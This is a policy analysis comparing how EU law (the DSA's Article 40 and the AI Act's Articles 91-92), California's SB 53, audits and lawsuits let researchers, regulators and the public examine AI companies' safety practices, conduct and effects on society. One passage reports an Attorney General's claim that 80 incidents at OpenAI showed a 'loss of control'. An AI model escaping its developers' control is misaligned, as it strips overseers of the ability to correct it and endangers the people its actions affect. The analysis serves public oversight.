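Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get data that a company would prefer not to share, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

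Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then decides whether to change the request. The researchers must make their results public free of charge, and the company has no right to review the paper for "appropriate context".

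The detailed rules took effect in October 2025, so there is little experience of them yet. The Commission has enforced related duties, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

The main problem for AI is that chatbots don't fit the law's categories well, so no stand-alone chatbot was on the Commission's list at the end of 2025. The Act defines a platform as a service that distributes its users' content to the public, but conversations with a chatbot are private. ChatGPT's web search looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported that about 120 million people in the EU used it each month in the half-year to September 2025, far above the threshold, and the Commission began to consider designating it. Even if the Commission does so, the duty might cover only conversations that involve a search. Researchers have a better chance of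 getting data on AI features inside services already on the list, such as Grok on X or the AI answers in Google Search.

### Reports to regulators

The EU's AI Act covers makers of general-purpose models, but the information they must disclose goes mainly to officials. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a model's provider to check whether it obeys the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. An official panel of scientists can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The staff who receive this information must protect trade secrets, so the public will normally see only what the provider has to publish, such as a summary of the material it used for training.

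Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the 3% limit would be about $2 billion. It is less clear how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, since its duties mostly concern models on the EU market.

The same gap was possible in the United States. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in April 2025 and found that most used "deploy" in a way that a court could interpret to include internal use, though few made this explicit. California's SB 53 explicitly defines deployment as making a model available to others, and has a separate duty for models that a company uses itself.

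Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer has told the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain either kind of report, because state law exempts them from public records rules. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of the incidents that doesn't identify the companies.

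The public can read the safety framework that each large developer must publish and the report released with each new model. But the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

| Law | Who receives the information | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers | Their published results |
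| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The European Commission | Normally nothing from the request itself |
| SB 53, risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| SB 53, safety incidents | The same office | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |

The company writes its own reports under SB 53, which gives them the same weakness as reports from an in-house institute. Illinois's audit law addresses this by bringing in an auditor, who can compare what a company does with what it has promised. The value of an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the public sees the findings or only a statement that an audit took place. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has the same conflict of interest as Accenture.

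Lawsuits sometimes reveal more than mandatory reports do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest it in court, but the accusation gave the public an incident count for a named company, which the state's yearly summary would not have done.

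### What each check can find

The checks differ in what they can cover as well as in who sees the results. The table compares their coverage of safety practice (how a company tests and controls its models), company conduct (whether it keeps its promises and reports its failures) and effects on society (such as changes in jobs, health or opinions).

| Check | Safety practice | Company conduct | Effects on society |
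|---|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | In detail, if the company publishes it | Poorly, since it would be judging its employer | Yes, among the company's own customers |
| METR inside Anthropic | Yes | Yes, including incidents | No, because customer data is off limits |
| OpenAI's four pilots | Parts of it | Not directly | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Only measures against the Act's listed risks | Indirectly | Yes, for designated services and listed risks |
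| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Yes, for officials | Whether it obeys the Act | Only severe risks |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only | Incidents and its own safety framework | No |

Embedded assessors and the American law are most useful for checking work on safety, where the Frontier Red Team already publishes a good deal. They do almost nothing to check the work of the economists and social scientists. METR's staff at Anthropic could discover that the company had ignored a warning about a dangerous model, but they have no access to the records that would show whether customers who buy Claude hire fewer graduates.

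Article 40 is the only one of these checks designed for research on society, and it is limited to listed risks, which include harm to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. An academic could therefore ask for data on teenagers who confide in a chatbot, if the Commission designates that chatbot. Unemployment and wages aren't on the list, so a study of graduate hiring would probably not qualify. The AI Act and SB 53 would not make companies disclose the data for such a study either, because both mainly address severe or catastrophic harm.

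So if an in-house economist found that a chatbot was putting young people out of work, and the company decided not to publish the study, none of these assessors or laws would probably make it public. Lawmakers could partly fix this by extending Article 40's procedure to stand-alone chatbots and adding effects on employment to its purposes.
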